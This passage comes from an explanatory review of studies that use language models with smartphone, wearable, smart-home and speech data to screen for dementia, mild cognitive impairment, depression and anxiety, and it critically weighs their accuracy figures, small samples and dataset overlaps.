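The results still call for caution because the drivers were mostly white and highly educated, and nobody has yet tested the model on a separate group. According to the abstract, driving also declined more in people with MCI, but the rates it gives for monthly trips are almost identical, at −0.50 in the MCI group and −0.52 in the unimpaired group. The evidence that the model can tell the groups apart is therefore stronger than the evidence that driving declines faster in people with MCI.

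Age also mattered in LongROAD, a larger American study of 2,977 drivers. *Sensor-Detected Differences in Behaviors of Older Drivers* reports that age was the strongest predictor of MCI or dementia, and that the share of trips close to home, trip length and hard braking also helped predict them. Only 64 drivers, or about 2%, had either condition. The researchers identified cases from yearly interviews and medical records, so they probably missed people whom no doctor had diagnosed.

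Small studies in homes can easily be inconclusive. *Clinical Outcomes of Passive Sensors in Remote Monitoring*, a systematic review, includes one that followed 49 people for two months with motion, bed and wearable sensors and a sensor-equipped medicine box. Those with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) were less active, slept less soundly and forgot their medicines more often, as one would expect, but none of the differences were statistically significant.

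### HDTwin: a language model with learned rules

None of these trained systems used a language model to reach the diagnosis. Sprint, Schmitter-Edgecombe and Cook combined the two approaches in *Building a Human Digital Twin (HDTwin) Using Large Language Models* (2024). They studied 124 older adults who lived independently, 49 of whom had MCI. Participants wore a smartwatch for at least two weeks. It recorded their movement and distance from home, asked four times a day how mentally sharp they felt, and invited them to talk about their day. It also gave them a simple 45-second n-back test, in which they said whether each shape matched the one before.

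The prompt gave GPT-3.5 rules for interpreting these data and asked it to apply them to a new person. Sprint and colleagues derived some of the rules by training decision trees, a conventional kind of model, on 50 of the participants. One such rule is that a person who scores above 4.5 out of 10 for distance travelled from home is more likely to be healthy. The researchers based further rules, for interpreting speech and test transcripts, on published research.

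The test group had 24 people with MCI and 24 without, so guessing would score 50%.

| What GPT-3.5 received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Movement and distance from home | 43% |
| Age, sex and education | 48% |
| Spoken diary | 57% |
| Transcript of a cognitive testing session | 61% |
| Self-rated sharpness and response rate | 65% |
| Shape test | 75% |
| Everything | 56% |
| A selected set of rules | 77% |

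The behaviour data alone did worse than guessing. This isn't a fair test of a detailed activity log, because the data reduced two weeks of each person's activity to the average and variance of movement and distance. Nearly all of HDTwin's final score came from the shape test, which measures thinking directly. With 48 people, the difference between 75% (36 correct) and 77% (37 correct) is one person.

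The model did worse with all the data than with the shape test alone. Sprint and colleagues made up the difference by trying different combinations of rules and keeping those that worked. They don't say which participants they used to judge the combinations. If they used the 48 in the test group, the 77% overstates the accuracy. The best single run reached 81% using the shape test and the behaviour data together. Behaviour data may therefore add a little to a cognitive test, but a best run is weak evidence.

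Sprint and colleagues emphasise that HDTwin beat conventional models, the best of which, XGBoost, scored 67%. Those models used all the numerical data, without the search that had helped GPT-3.5 so much. A more informative comparison would be with a short program that applied the selected numerical rules without a language model. With the shape test alone, GPT-3.5's accuracy was the same in all 30 runs, as one would expect of such a program.

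The language model made more of its own judgements when it rated the transcripts. In one example it gave the highest rating to a participant who had listed eight words beginning with S, although its prompt included no standard for how many words a healthy person of that age should list. Even with access to a cognitive testing session, it reached only 61%. HDTwin's average sensitivity was 63%, so it would have missed about nine of the 24 people with MCI.

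### Cog-TiPRO: commands to a voice assistant

Requests to a voice assistant for music, timers and the weather also leave a record of behaviour. *Cog-TiPRO* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) collected 18 months of such commands from 15 people, who each gave Amazon's Alexa about 47 a week. It classed the eight people who scored below 26 on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment as having MCI and the other seven as healthy. This single score is a much weaker reference standard than the interviews and scans used in *ADMarker*.

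The language model's job was to read each month's commands and describe features that might indicate impairment. Another program converted the descriptions into numbers, a third extracted features from the sound of the voice, and a neural network trained on the other 14 people made the prediction. The full system, with GPT-4o-mini as the language model, scored 73.8%. Its parts show how little of this came from the words:

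| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini's descriptions of the commands, without sound | 53–54% |
| Sound of the voice only | 66.7% |
| Full system before refining the prompt | 46.7% |
| Full system | 73.8% |

Calling everyone impaired would score 53%, so the basic descriptions from GPT-4o-mini did not help. Sound alone was right for the equivalent of ten people out of 15, and the full system for about eleven. The newer GPT-4.1-mini did no better than GPT-4o-mini, either alone or in the full system.

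Refining the prompt improved the results considerably, but this was a form of training. The initial prompt contained examples from both groups. GPT-4o-mini then guessed who was impaired, received the cases it had got wrong, and rewrote the prompt to avoid similar errors. Qi and colleagues don't make clear whether they kept the test person's commands out of this process. If they didn't, some of the improvement could come from using the test answers to refine the prompt.

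The refined prompt produced specific observations that a clinician could follow up, such as three or more identical requests within 30 seconds, abandoned corrections, and a narrow range of commands. Each has explanations other than dementia; for example, people repeat themselves when Alexa mishears them.

### Leaving the detection to statistics

Civitarese and Bettini (2026), in *X-BCD*, give the language model a smaller role. They followed 17 people with MCI at home for 12 to 30 months, using a sleep sensor under the mattress, a smartwatch and a temperature sensor above the hob. One statistical method detects dates on which a person's habits changed for at least three months. A second groups similar days into routines and identifies which routines persisted, shifted, merged or disappeared. The language model, MedGemma 27B, then describes the change in words and cautiously suggests what it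 might mean.

This design avoids several problems that affected LLMSense. It compares people with their own past, and the model can't miss a change that was already detected statistically. The model can still describe a change wrongly, but neurologists who checked a sample found that the sensor data supported every description. The neurologists were collaborators on the study, so an independent check would be stronger evidence.

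It is still unclear whether the changes mean anything medically. Nobody had recorded when the participants' habits really changed, so Civitarese and Bettini could not measure accuracy. Instead, they compared eight people whose MCI came from a degenerative brain disease with nine whose MCI did not. Several people in the first group changed their cooking habits, compared with one in the second, which fits the idea that complex tasks suffer early. The second group had more sleep changes overall, but the first had larger changes in sleep stages. Civitarese and Bettini suggest a clinical reason for each pattern, but with groups this small, the patterns could also be due to chance. They also warn that travel, the seasons, and gaps and faults in the record can set off the detector.

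### Would a newer model do better?

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the LLMSense dementia test with a leading model from 2025 or 2026. Newer models are clearly better at handling similar data. In *WearableQA* (2026), a set of health questions about real wearable data, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.6 on one measure and GPT-4o scored 23.8. The 76% therefore doesn't show how well the best current models would do. The two-step summary may also matter less now, since current models can take in far more than 5,000 tokens at once.

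A repeat study could borrow from *OpenMHC* (2026), which tested two Gemini models on predicting 32 outcomes from wearable data. The models received each week of data either as summary statistics in text or as a heat map. *OpenMHC* also tested an agent with tools and three solved examples. For dementia, it would be worth adding one prompt with the person's age but no activity log, and another with activities labelled by a real activity-recognition system instead of by hand.

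The old experiment included only 16 people, too few to measure any model's accuracy precisely. Even if a new model classified all of them correctly, the 95% interval for its accuracy would run from about 81% to 100%. The interval for specificity, which would rest on the four unimpaired people, would run from about 51% to 100%, so the model might still wrongly flag almost half of all unimpaired people.

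## Dementia from speech and writing

Speech is easier to collect than a month of activity data because a useful sample takes a minute or two. Researchers also already share several collections of recordings from people with known diagnoses. Language models usually receive a transcript, so researchers could apply the same methods to letters or emails, but the studies below all used speech.

### The picture and the recordings

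In the usual task, a person describes the Cookie Theft picture, a drawing from a standard test for language disorders. It shows a boy standing on a stool to take cookies from a jar while water overflows from a sink. Because everyone describes the same scene, researchers can compare what people mention, which words they choose and where they hesitate.

Most English-language research relies on the Pitt Corpus, part of an online archive called DementiaBank. It has about 550 recordings of this task from 291 people, some of whom came back for repeat visits. The organisers of several research competitions then drew smaller datasets from it. Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, give the sizes:

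| Dataset | Recordings | Alzheimer's disease | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt | 552 | 309 | 243 |
| ADReSS | 156 | 78 | 78 |
| ADReSSo and ADReSS-M | 237 | 122 | 115 |

These datasets overlap, so results on two of them are not independent. In *Toward Generalizable Cognitive Impairment Detection with Speech-Based Multimodal Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report 92.4% accuracy after merging ADReSS and ADReSSo, which they describe as coming from distinct groups of speakers, into a set of 393 recordings. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech*, merged the same two datasets and had 330 recordings after removing duplicates. Some of Huang and colleagues' test recordings may therefore also have been in their training data, which would inflate their reported accuracy.

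The people in these datasets also differ from the people screening is meant to find. In the ADReSSo test set, the impaired group averaged 18.9 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short cognitive test, and the controls averaged 28.9. That test alone would distinguish most of the impaired people from the controls.

Newer collections have better diagnoses. *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (Braun, Witzl and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings of 208 German speakers from nine memory clinics doing eight speaking tasks, with biomarker results for the patients. But the study excluded people with signs of depression, untreated thyroid disease or a vitamin deficiency. Doctors have to distinguish these conditions from dementia, so classifying the speakers in this corpus is still easier than diagnosing patients in a clinic.

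### Three ways to use a language model

Suppose the 78-year-old woman describes the picture like this (the transcript is invented):

> There's a boy up on the stool. He's getting the, um, the things. And the sink is running away.

The simplest method is to give the model a transcript and ask whether the speaker is cognitively impaired. The model might answer "impaired" and point to the hesitation, the vague word "things" where most people would say "cookies", and the odd phrase about the sink. All three observations are reasonable, but they could also arise because the speaker is tired, has forgotten her glasses or is speaking her second language.

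The second method doesn't ask the model anything. Because it is trained to predict the next word, it assigns a probability to every word in a text, and researchers can use these probabilities to measure how predictable a person's speech is. *Alzheimer's Dementia Detection Using Perplexity from Paired Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual formula for a text of N words:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × the sum of log P(word) )

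P(word) is the probability of each word given the words before it. The table applies the formula to the woman's last sentence (without "And") and to a more ordinary version of it. The probabilities are invented.

| | The | sink | is | running | last word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "… running over" | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| "… running away" | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 11.5 |

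A perplexity of 11.5 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 11 or 12 equally likely words. One odd word more than doubled the perplexity. The word "things" was one of the main clues for the verdict, but it is so common that it may barely raise the perplexity.

Some researchers train one language model on transcripts of healthy people and another on transcripts of people with dementia, then check which predicts a new person's speech better, as measured by lower perplexity. *A Tale of Two Perplexities* (2020) credits the idea to earlier work by Wankerl and colleagues. In 2023, Colla, Delsanto and colleagues reported in *Semantic Coherence Markers for the Early Diagnosis of the Alzheimer Disease* that their best perplexity models classified every person correctly. A perfect score is hard to believe, since the clinical diagnoses that models are scored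 against are sometimes wrong.

The third method is fine-tuning, which turns the language model into a supervised model by training it further on transcripts labelled with diagnoses. The model may learn to produce the right label as its next word, or researchers may attach a small classifier to its internal calculations.

### Comparing the methods

Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Adaptation Strategies in Speech-Based Cognitive Screening*, compared these approaches in the journal JMIR AI. They used ADReSSo, with 71 people in the test set, 35 of them impaired. The table gives F1 for the impaired group in three small models:

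| Model | Zero-shot | With solved examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| LLaMA 8B | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Calling all 71 people impaired would score 0.66. Without examples, two of the three models scored lower. (The paper's abstract gives LLaMA 8B's score as 0.65 instead of 0.55, which is still just below 0.66.) GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 0.81 with examples and 0.79 after fine-tuning.

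Zero-shot models given both audio and transcripts tended to favour one answer. GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 for impaired people but 0.29 for unimpaired people because it classified too many people as impaired. Qwen 2.5 Omni tended to classify people as unimpaired. A zero-shot classification may therefore depend as much on the choice of model as on the speaker.

MedAlpaca, a model with extra training on medical text, scored only 0.06 after the first kind of fine-tuning, probably because it often failed to output the required label. It scored 0.81 with an attached classifier, so the low score is weak evidence about its medical knowledge.

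The fine-tuned GPT-4o correctly classified 28 of the 35 impaired people and 28 of the 36 others, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 78%. If it performed equally well on 1,000 older people, 100 of them impaired, it would flag 80 of the impaired people and 200 of the others, so only 29% of those flagged would be impaired.

Taherinezhad and colleagues then tested the models on the Delaware dataset, which has 99 people with MCI and 106 without, and includes several speaking tasks. Distinguishing these two groups is closer to early detection. Fine-tuned LLaMA 8B scored 0.76 and fine-tuned GPT-4o scored 0.82, while labelling everyone as impaired would score about 0.65. With solved examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, the two models scored 0.74 and 0.80, so fine-tuning added little.

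The researchers retrained the models on Delaware participants for what the paper calls an external validation. The result therefore shows that the training method works on a second dataset, but not that a model trained on one group can assess another. The test set had only 41 people, and the paper's narrow intervals (0.02 and 0.03) describe variation between training runs, not the uncertainty from testing so few people.

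Other direct tests of general models are also discouraging. Cui and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash two solved examples per category along with each recording. It was right 64% of the time on their merged ADReSS data and 39% on a Mandarin dataset with three categories, where random guessing would score 33%. The speech model they trained scored 89% and 86% on the same datasets. None of these studies tested the diagnoses of a leading 2026 model, so current models may do better.

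### How typical is the speech?

Pinto-Alva, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Behavioral Typicality as a Training-Free Screening Signal for Dementia*, extended the idea of predictability to gaze and speech sounds. They recorded people describing the Cookie Theft picture and used existing models, none trained on dementia data, to score how typical each person's words, gaze and speech sounds were. They then put the three scores on a common scale and averaged them.

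| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words | 0.79 |
| Gaze | 0.73 |
| Speech sounds | 0.65 |
| All three | 0.94 |

The combined result comes from 38 people, 14 of whom had dementia. The controls were relatives and companions of patients, and nobody had tested their cognition. The researchers tried ten ways of scoring gaze and used the best one in the combination, which they acknowledge makes the result optimistic.

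People with dementia used more fillers such as "um", but removing the fillers slightly increased the difference between the groups' scores for words. Scoring each sentence separately reduced the difference. These results suggest that the score depends on what people say and how it fits together, not just on hesitation.

Pinto-Alva and colleagues then scored 549 Pitt transcripts. In all eight models that predict text from left to right, people with dementia were again less predictable on average, but the difference averaged only 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 1.24 for the best model in the original sample. If the scores follow a bell curve, 0.35 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.60, which is too low for screening. Two models of another type, BERT and RoBERTa, gave the opposite result.

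The scores for speech sounds also reversed on Pitt, possibly because its recordings were made over many years with different equipment. Pitt has no gaze data, so nobody has tested the three-part combination on new people.

### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Writing out its reasoning before answering might help a model detect more in a transcript, or it might lead the model to a diagnosis the transcript doesn't support. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Need Reasoning to Classify Dementia from Speech?* (Wang, Rezaii and colleagues, July 2026) tested this on ADReSS and on LEADS, a study of early-onset Alzheimer's disease whose participants averaged 57 years old. The main model was Qwen2.5-Omni, which accepts both sound and text.

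To teach Qwen to reason, the researchers gave a stronger model each transcript with the correct diagnosis and asked it to explain why the diagnosis fitted. They trained Qwen to write similar explanations, then trained it further by rewarding correct answers. They also trained a small classifier on Qwen's internal calculations, with and without these explanations.

| Method | AUC on ADReSS | AUC on LEADS |
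|---|---|---|
| Qwen, zero-shot | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Classifier on Qwen's internal calculations, no explanations | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Classifier with Qwen's own explanations, after training to reason | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Older text and speech models, trained on the task | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Reasoning improved results on one dataset and worsened them on the other, and it did not beat the older models on either. The classifier's good results show that Qwen's internal calculations contain useful information that is missing from its zero-shot answers.

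The explanations helped more when the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on the other, raising AUC from 0.78 to 0.82 on ADReSS and from 0.78 to 0.85 on LEADS. These gains are uncertain because the scores varied widely between repeated tests. Even with the explanations, the scores remained below those from training and testing on the same dataset.

The JMIR AI comparison also found that prompting models to reason as three experts, including a speech-language pathologist, raised F1 from 0.55 to 0.71 for LLaMA 8B but lowered it from 0.73 to 0.68 for LLaMA 3B.

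### From a picture to a clinical interview

A clinical interview includes questions about memory, sleep and mood, so it can reveal more than how someone speaks when describing a picture. *Reading between the Lines* (Braun, Rüggeberg and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of such interviews, lasting 6 to 34 minutes, with 154 German speakers at a dementia screening service. Three openly available language models used the transcripts to rate each person's dementia and depression from 0 to 4, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts.

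| Method | Average error, depression | Average error, dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Best direct zero-shot rating | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| Best rating after the model first scored features of the language | 0.61 | 1.11 |
| Best regression trained on features that the model had scored | 0.58 | 0.78 |

For the regression, the language model scored features such as word-finding difficulty, repetition, reported sleep and reported mood. A conventional statistical model then learned how these scores related to the experts' ratings. This made little difference for depression but cut the error for dementia by about a third.

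One likely reason is that the interviewer asks directly about mood, sleep and appetite, which people can often describe themselves. People with dementia may be unaware of their decline, so their answers can sound reassuring. The depression ratings were also based partly on the person's history, which may have given the experts and the models some of the same information.

Part of the improvement for dementia may come from learning how the experts used the scale. Even the least accurate regression had an error of 0.98, lower than any zero-shot rating's. The paper doesn't report the error from giving everyone the same typical rating. If all five levels were equally common, rating everyone 2 would give an average error of 1.2, about the same as the zero-shot models' error for dementia.

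### What survives a change of setting

In *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used four collections of recordings, one in English and three in Mandarin, training on three and testing on the fourth in rotation. A text model's AUC ranged from 0.52, close to chance, to 0.97, so its average of 0.77 is a poor guide to how well it would work in a new clinic. The 0.97 result should also be checked for people who appear in more than one collection, given the overlaps among the Pitt datasets.

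They also examined 70 features of speech, such as pause length and vocabulary. For 59 of them, the difference between impaired and unimpaired people changed direction in at least one collection. Their definition of a change counts even tiny differences. A feature unrelated to impairment would be equally likely to differ in either direction in each collection, so it would have an 87.5% chance of changing direction somewhere among the four. If all 70 features were unrelated to impairment, about 61 would reverse by chance. The result is therefore better evidence that most features carry little consistent information than that they truly reverse.

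A few features were consistent. Impaired people used a higher proportion of pronouns in all four collections, which fits the common observation that they say "he" or "it" when they can't find a noun. But the best single feature averaged an AUC of only 0.66.

**Recording.** Processing recordings can change the apparent signs of disease. In one of the Mandarin collections, recordings of impaired people contained less silence than those of the others, the reverse of the usual pattern. Cui and colleagues note that the collection's organisers had removed pauses, which may explain the result. Sun and colleagues found that models trained on noise-reduced versions of Pitt often did better on similar recordings but worse on an independent set of 56 English recordings, where the model trained on the original, noisy Pitt recordings did best.

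Some information carries over between languages. Lu and colleagues' text model, trained only on Mandarin, reached an AUC of 0.74 on the English Pitt dataset. *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (2026), a review, cites a study with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.84 across pairs of languages. *Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) found good transfer between English datasets and poor transfer between languages, but its English dementia datasets included Pitt and ADReSS, which share recordings.

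Cui and colleagues asked 166 people in Beijing to name animals, describe two pictures and talk about themselves for three minutes. Their model sorted people into three levels of impairment with 64% accuracy from the personal talk and 51% to 55% from the other tasks. The personal talk may have given better results because free speech reveals more about thinking, or because the instructions asked people to discuss their health and some may have mentioned memory problems. The reference standard was weak because it relied on scores from two short cognitive tests.

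**Education** is the least tested change. ADReSS and ADReSSo balance the groups by age and sex but not by schooling, and Pinto-Alva and colleagues knew the education of only seven participants. Language models learn mainly from written text, so the speech of someone with little schooling may be less predictable to them even if that person is well. Pinto-Alva and colleagues warn of a similar problem for speakers of African American English and people with non-native accents. *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* records years of education, so researchers could use it to check whether a model still separates impaired from unimpaired people with similar schooling.

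## Depression and anxiety from phones and wearables

Most studies of depression and anxiety compare a model's predictions with people's self-reports on questionnaires. Questionnaires cost little and people can repeat them every week, so these studies have far more data than dementia studies. But even a model that predicted every answer correctly would only have predicted self-reports, which are a weaker reference standard than a clinician's diagnosis.

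Several of the studies below use the PHQ-4, which has four questions about the past two weeks. Two are about depression (feeling down, and having little interest or pleasure in things) and two are about anxiety (feeling nervous, and being unable to stop worrying). Each answer scores from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", so each half gives a score from 0 to 6. A high score is a reason for a proper assessment.

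Depression often disturbs sleep and reduces interest in going out, and a phone and wristband can record signs of both. *Predicting and Monitoring Symptoms in Patients Diagnosed With Depression Using Smartphone Data* (2024) adds that psychiatric interviews rely on patients' recollections, which can be wrong, whereas devices record continuously.

### The difficulty for any method

*GLOBEM Dataset* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) followed 497 undergraduates at an American university for ten weeks each spring from 2018 to 2021, some of them in more than one year. A phone app recorded location, screen use, calls and nearby Bluetooth devices, and a Fitbit recorded steps and sleep. The students also reported their symptoms every week, using the PHQ-4 in all but the first year.

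The researchers trained 18 algorithms to predict from four weeks of data whether a student had at least mild symptoms, meaning a PHQ-4 score above 2 out of 12. About 47% of the weekly reports had scores above 2. The researchers call the task depression detection, but the score also includes answers to anxiety questions. The table gives balanced accuracy, on which random guessing scores 0.50.

| Test | Lowest score | Highest score |
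|---|---|---|
| Same students, later weeks of the same year | 0.495 | 0.691 |
| A year left out of the training data | 0.498 | 0.547 |
| Before the pandemic to after it began, and the reverse | 0.495 | 0.528 |
| Students who took part in several years, tested in a different year | 0.480 | 0.573 |

The algorithm that scored 0.691 in the first test scored 0.502 in the second. One likely reason is that it had learned about particular students. In a separate test, a simple model given 50 days from each student's record matched new days to the right one of 705 records 46% of the time. An algorithm that can recognise a student may predict that student's usual score, which doesn't help with someone new.

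The signs of depression were also weak. In all four years, students with higher depression scores slept less and unlocked their phones more at night. These were the strongest links, with correlations above 0.1, but a correlation of 0.1 explains only about 1% of the variation in scores. Other influences on behaviour can be much larger. Daily steps fell by nearly half when the pandemic began, so an algorithm trained to associate few steps with depression could have flagged much of the student body as depressed.

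Some of the same researchers also reran nine published methods on data from students at two universities. One method with a published balanced accuracy of 0.855 scored 0.572 on the new students. The methods that predicted symptoms at the end of term fell by an average of about 16 percentage points. Missing types of sensor data explained part of this, but some methods fell by more than 20 points even with all their original inputs.

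### The first language-model tests

A zero-shot language model has not been fitted to one group of students, so it might avoid this problem. *Health-LLM* (Kim, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an early broad test, compared 12 models on ten tasks from four wearable datasets, including predicting depression and anxiety scores in GLOBEM. With a basic prompt, the model received figures such as average steps and minutes of sleep and had to predict a score.

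Zero-shot answers were comparable to those of conventional models built for each task. Adding the user's age and sex, day-by-day values or "health knowledge" to the prompt improved results by up to 23.8%. In the example prompt, the health knowledge was only a sentence explaining what the score measured. A smaller, fine-tuned model came first on eight of the ten tasks.

### How OAK-Mind works

In *OAK-Mind*, Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a student's symptoms had improved, stayed the same or worsened since an earlier questionnaire, rather than whether the student had symptoms. Their system received the student's first score and two 14-day records of behaviour, one from before each questionnaire. The questionnaires were at least 50 days apart.

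All the agents in OAK-Mind are the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with different prompts. They work in three stages:

1. Four behaviour agents each concentrate on one area: sleep, physical activity, movement between places, or phone use. Each compares the daily values in the two records and writes a short account of what changed.
2. A synthesis agent receives the four accounts and the first score. It considers whether the accounts agree and writes an overall assessment.
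3. A rating agent uses this assessment to estimate the student's new answers to the two depression or anxiety questions. It adds them up and compares the total with the first score.

Suppose a student first scored 3 for depression and then began sleeping more regularly and going out more. The rating agent might estimate new answers of 1 and 1, which total 2, and predict "improved".

Each behaviour agent also received a sentence or two summarising research. The summary for anxiety and phone use, for example, linked higher anxiety with more screen time, especially at night, and more frequent unlocking. To produce these summaries, Ji and colleagues searched medical, psychological and computing databases and found 73,225 records. One language model screened the abstracts for relevance, and another extracted more than three million relationships from the remaining material. The researchers then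 selected and summarised the relationships that matched each area of behaviour. The screening did not assess study quality, so weak findings could pass as easily as strong ones.

The system had no solved examples from other students, but it needed each student's first questionnaire. It could therefore monitor students who had already completed one, but could not screen those who hadn't.

### How well it worked

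Ji and colleagues tested OAK-Mind on GLOBEM and on College Experience, another study of American students. Each student in the test supplied one pair of questionnaires, giving 124 pairs from GLOBEM and 40 from College Experience. The table gives each method's accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Depression, GLOBEM | Depression, College Experience | Anxiety, GLOBEM | Anxiety, College Experience |
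|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "stable" | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Four earlier zero-shot prompts | 0.29–0.34 | 0.34–0.41 | 0.35–0.38 | 0.30–0.33 |
| Best of five supervised models | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| OAK-Mind | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

OAK-Mind had the highest accuracy on all four tasks. For depression on GLOBEM, it made about 11 more correct predictions than the best supervised model and 13 or 14 more than always answering "stable". Its lead over the best supervised model was one or two students for depression on College Experience and about one student or fewer on each anxiety task.

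The 95% interval for the 56% result is about 47% to 64%, so its lower end is just above the 45% from always answering "stable". For the 52% result, the interval is about 37% to 67%, which includes both the majority-class baseline and the best supervised model. The five runs do not narrow these intervals because they all used the same students. All the methods were tested on the same pairs, so a more precise comparison would count the students that only one of two methods classified correctly. Ji and colleagues do not report that count.

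The supervised models were fairly weak baselines. They had only 290 training pairs from GLOBEM and 93 from College Experience, and several did worse than always answering "stable". The results support using a staged prompt when labelled data are scarce, but they do not show how such a prompt would compare with a model trained on thousands of people.

The results look better on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers among students who improved, stayed the same and worsened. Always answering "stable" therefore scores 0.33. OAK-Mind scored 0.57 for depression on GLOBEM. Its F1, averaged over the three answers, was only 0.46, which suggests that it predicted some answers much worse than others.

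Ji and colleagues also tried a plain prompt, which gave GPT-5.4 the same data and asked directly for an answer. In three of the four tasks, its accuracy, balanced accuracy and both versions of F1 matched the majority-class baseline to two decimal places, so GPT-5.4 probably answered "stable" almost every time. The table could also contain an error, because the same model gave more varied answers to the earlier zero-shot prompts.

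Ji and colleagues also report improvements over plain prompting for four other models. The largest was a 122% rise in average F1 for depression with GPT-5.2. Always answering "stable" scores 0.21 on that measure, and a 122% rise from there would reach only about 0.47.

### Supplied literature or staged structure?

Ji and colleagues ran an ablation, removing parts of OAK-Mind in turn to see which mattered. The table again shows accuracy.

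| Version | Depression, GLOBEM | Depression, College Experience | Anxiety, GLOBEM | Anxiety, College Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| No supplied literature | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| One behaviour agent instead of four | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| No rating agent | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Rating agent only | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

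Removing the literature lowered accuracy by 0.01 to 0.04, or one to four students per task. On GLOBEM, average F1 for depression rose slightly without it. Removing part of the staged structure usually lowered accuracy more, by up to 0.19 when the rating agent was removed. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from dividing up the work and tying the answer to the questionnaire.

Medical knowledge may still matter for this task, even though the literature had a small effect. GPT-5.4 had probably learned the connection between poor sleep and depression in training, so a sentence repeating it would add little. Some of the guidance also appeared elsewhere in the prompts. The activity agent's literature summary described "partial re-engagement" as a sign of improvement, and its task instructions were to treat it as meaningful improvement. If those instructions stayed in place, removing the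 summary left some of the same knowledge in the prompt.

One example shows how separate agents might help. A student scored zero for depression both times, although their sleep had worsened and their activity and movement had partly improved. The four agents reported these changes separately, and the full system correctly answered "stable". The version with one behaviour agent gave more weight to sleep and answered "worsened". The case also shows that behaviour can change noticeably while reported symptoms stay the same. Ji and colleagues selected it as an illustration, so it does not show how often separate agents prevent such errors.

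### What the score leaves open

The first questionnaire score helps predict how the score will change, even without sensor data. The scale runs from 0 to 6, so a student who starts at either end can move in only one direction. People with unusually high scores also tend to score lower the next time, because a high score often reflects a particularly bad fortnight.

Every method in the main comparison received the first score, and every version in the ablation kept the sensor data, so the results don't show how much of the 56% came from the phone and wristband. The supervised models did less well even with the first score, which is some evidence that the score was not enough by itself. But they had to learn its importance from a few hundred examples that also contained many other measurements. Running OAK-Mind with the first score and no sensor data would show how much the sensor data contributed.

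The depression prompts may also have influenced the results. They instructed the behaviour and synthesis agents to count partial easing as improvement, but included no matching instruction for partial worsening. This imbalance would help in a group where many people were improving, but it could cause the agents to miss people who were starting to get worse, whom a monitoring system most needs to find.

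Ji and colleagues acknowledge several limits:

- **Students.** Both datasets come from college students, and the College Experience test included only iPhone users. Nothing in the results shows how the system would do with the 78-year-old woman, whose sleep, health and phone habits are likely to be very different.
- **Complete records.** The researchers kept only questionnaires preceded by 14 days of complete data. Someone who stops charging a wristband because of low mood would drop out of such a test.
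- **Small changes in self-report.** Any change in the score counted as improvement or worsening. Moving from "not at all" to "several days" on one question is enough, and it may mean little clinically.
- **No clinical assessment.** No clinician examined the students or judged whether their condition had changed.

They also did not test whether the agents' written accounts matched the data. An account of why a student went out less can sound convincing even if it includes a cause that no sensor recorded.

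### Cancer survivors in PULSE

In *PULSE*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2026) studied 50 adults who had had cancer. Their average age was 53.5, and 90% were women. For five weeks, they received a phone survey about their mood three times a day, with an optional short diary entry. Their phones also recorded movement, location, screen use and estimated sleep.

The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to predict four yes-or-no answers for each of 4,112 completed surveys: whether the person's positive mood was high by their own standards, whether their negative mood was high by their own standards, whether they wanted to change how they felt, and whether they were available for support. The aim was to offer help at a suitable moment, so none of the four answers is a diagnosis of depression or anxiety.

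In one version, the model received a fixed summary and answered in a single step. In the other, it worked as an agent with eight tools and could examine particular hours, compare a measurement with the person's usual level, or look for similar days in the past. The table gives balanced accuracy averaged over the four answers. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Information about the current moment | Single prompt | Agent with tools |
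|---|---|---|
| Phone data, no current diary entry | 0.515 | 0.637 |
| Phone data and current diary entry | 0.601 | 0.725 |

Without the current diary entry, a single prompt was hardly better than guessing. The agent did better on all four answers, with the largest gap on availability (0.713 against 0.542). Extra computing does not seem to explain the difference, because the agent's lead barely changed when the researchers ran the single prompt with the diary seven times and took a majority vote.

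Besides phone data, the agent could look up the person's earlier answers about availability and the wish to change their mood. Its instructions also required it to retrieve similar cases from 349 other participants, with their answers, so PULSE was not zero-shot. The single prompt also included solved cases from other people, so those cases alone cannot explain the agent's advantage. But the agent had more information about each person's past, and Wang and colleagues did not test the tools separately. The improvement could come from better reasoning, the extra information or both.

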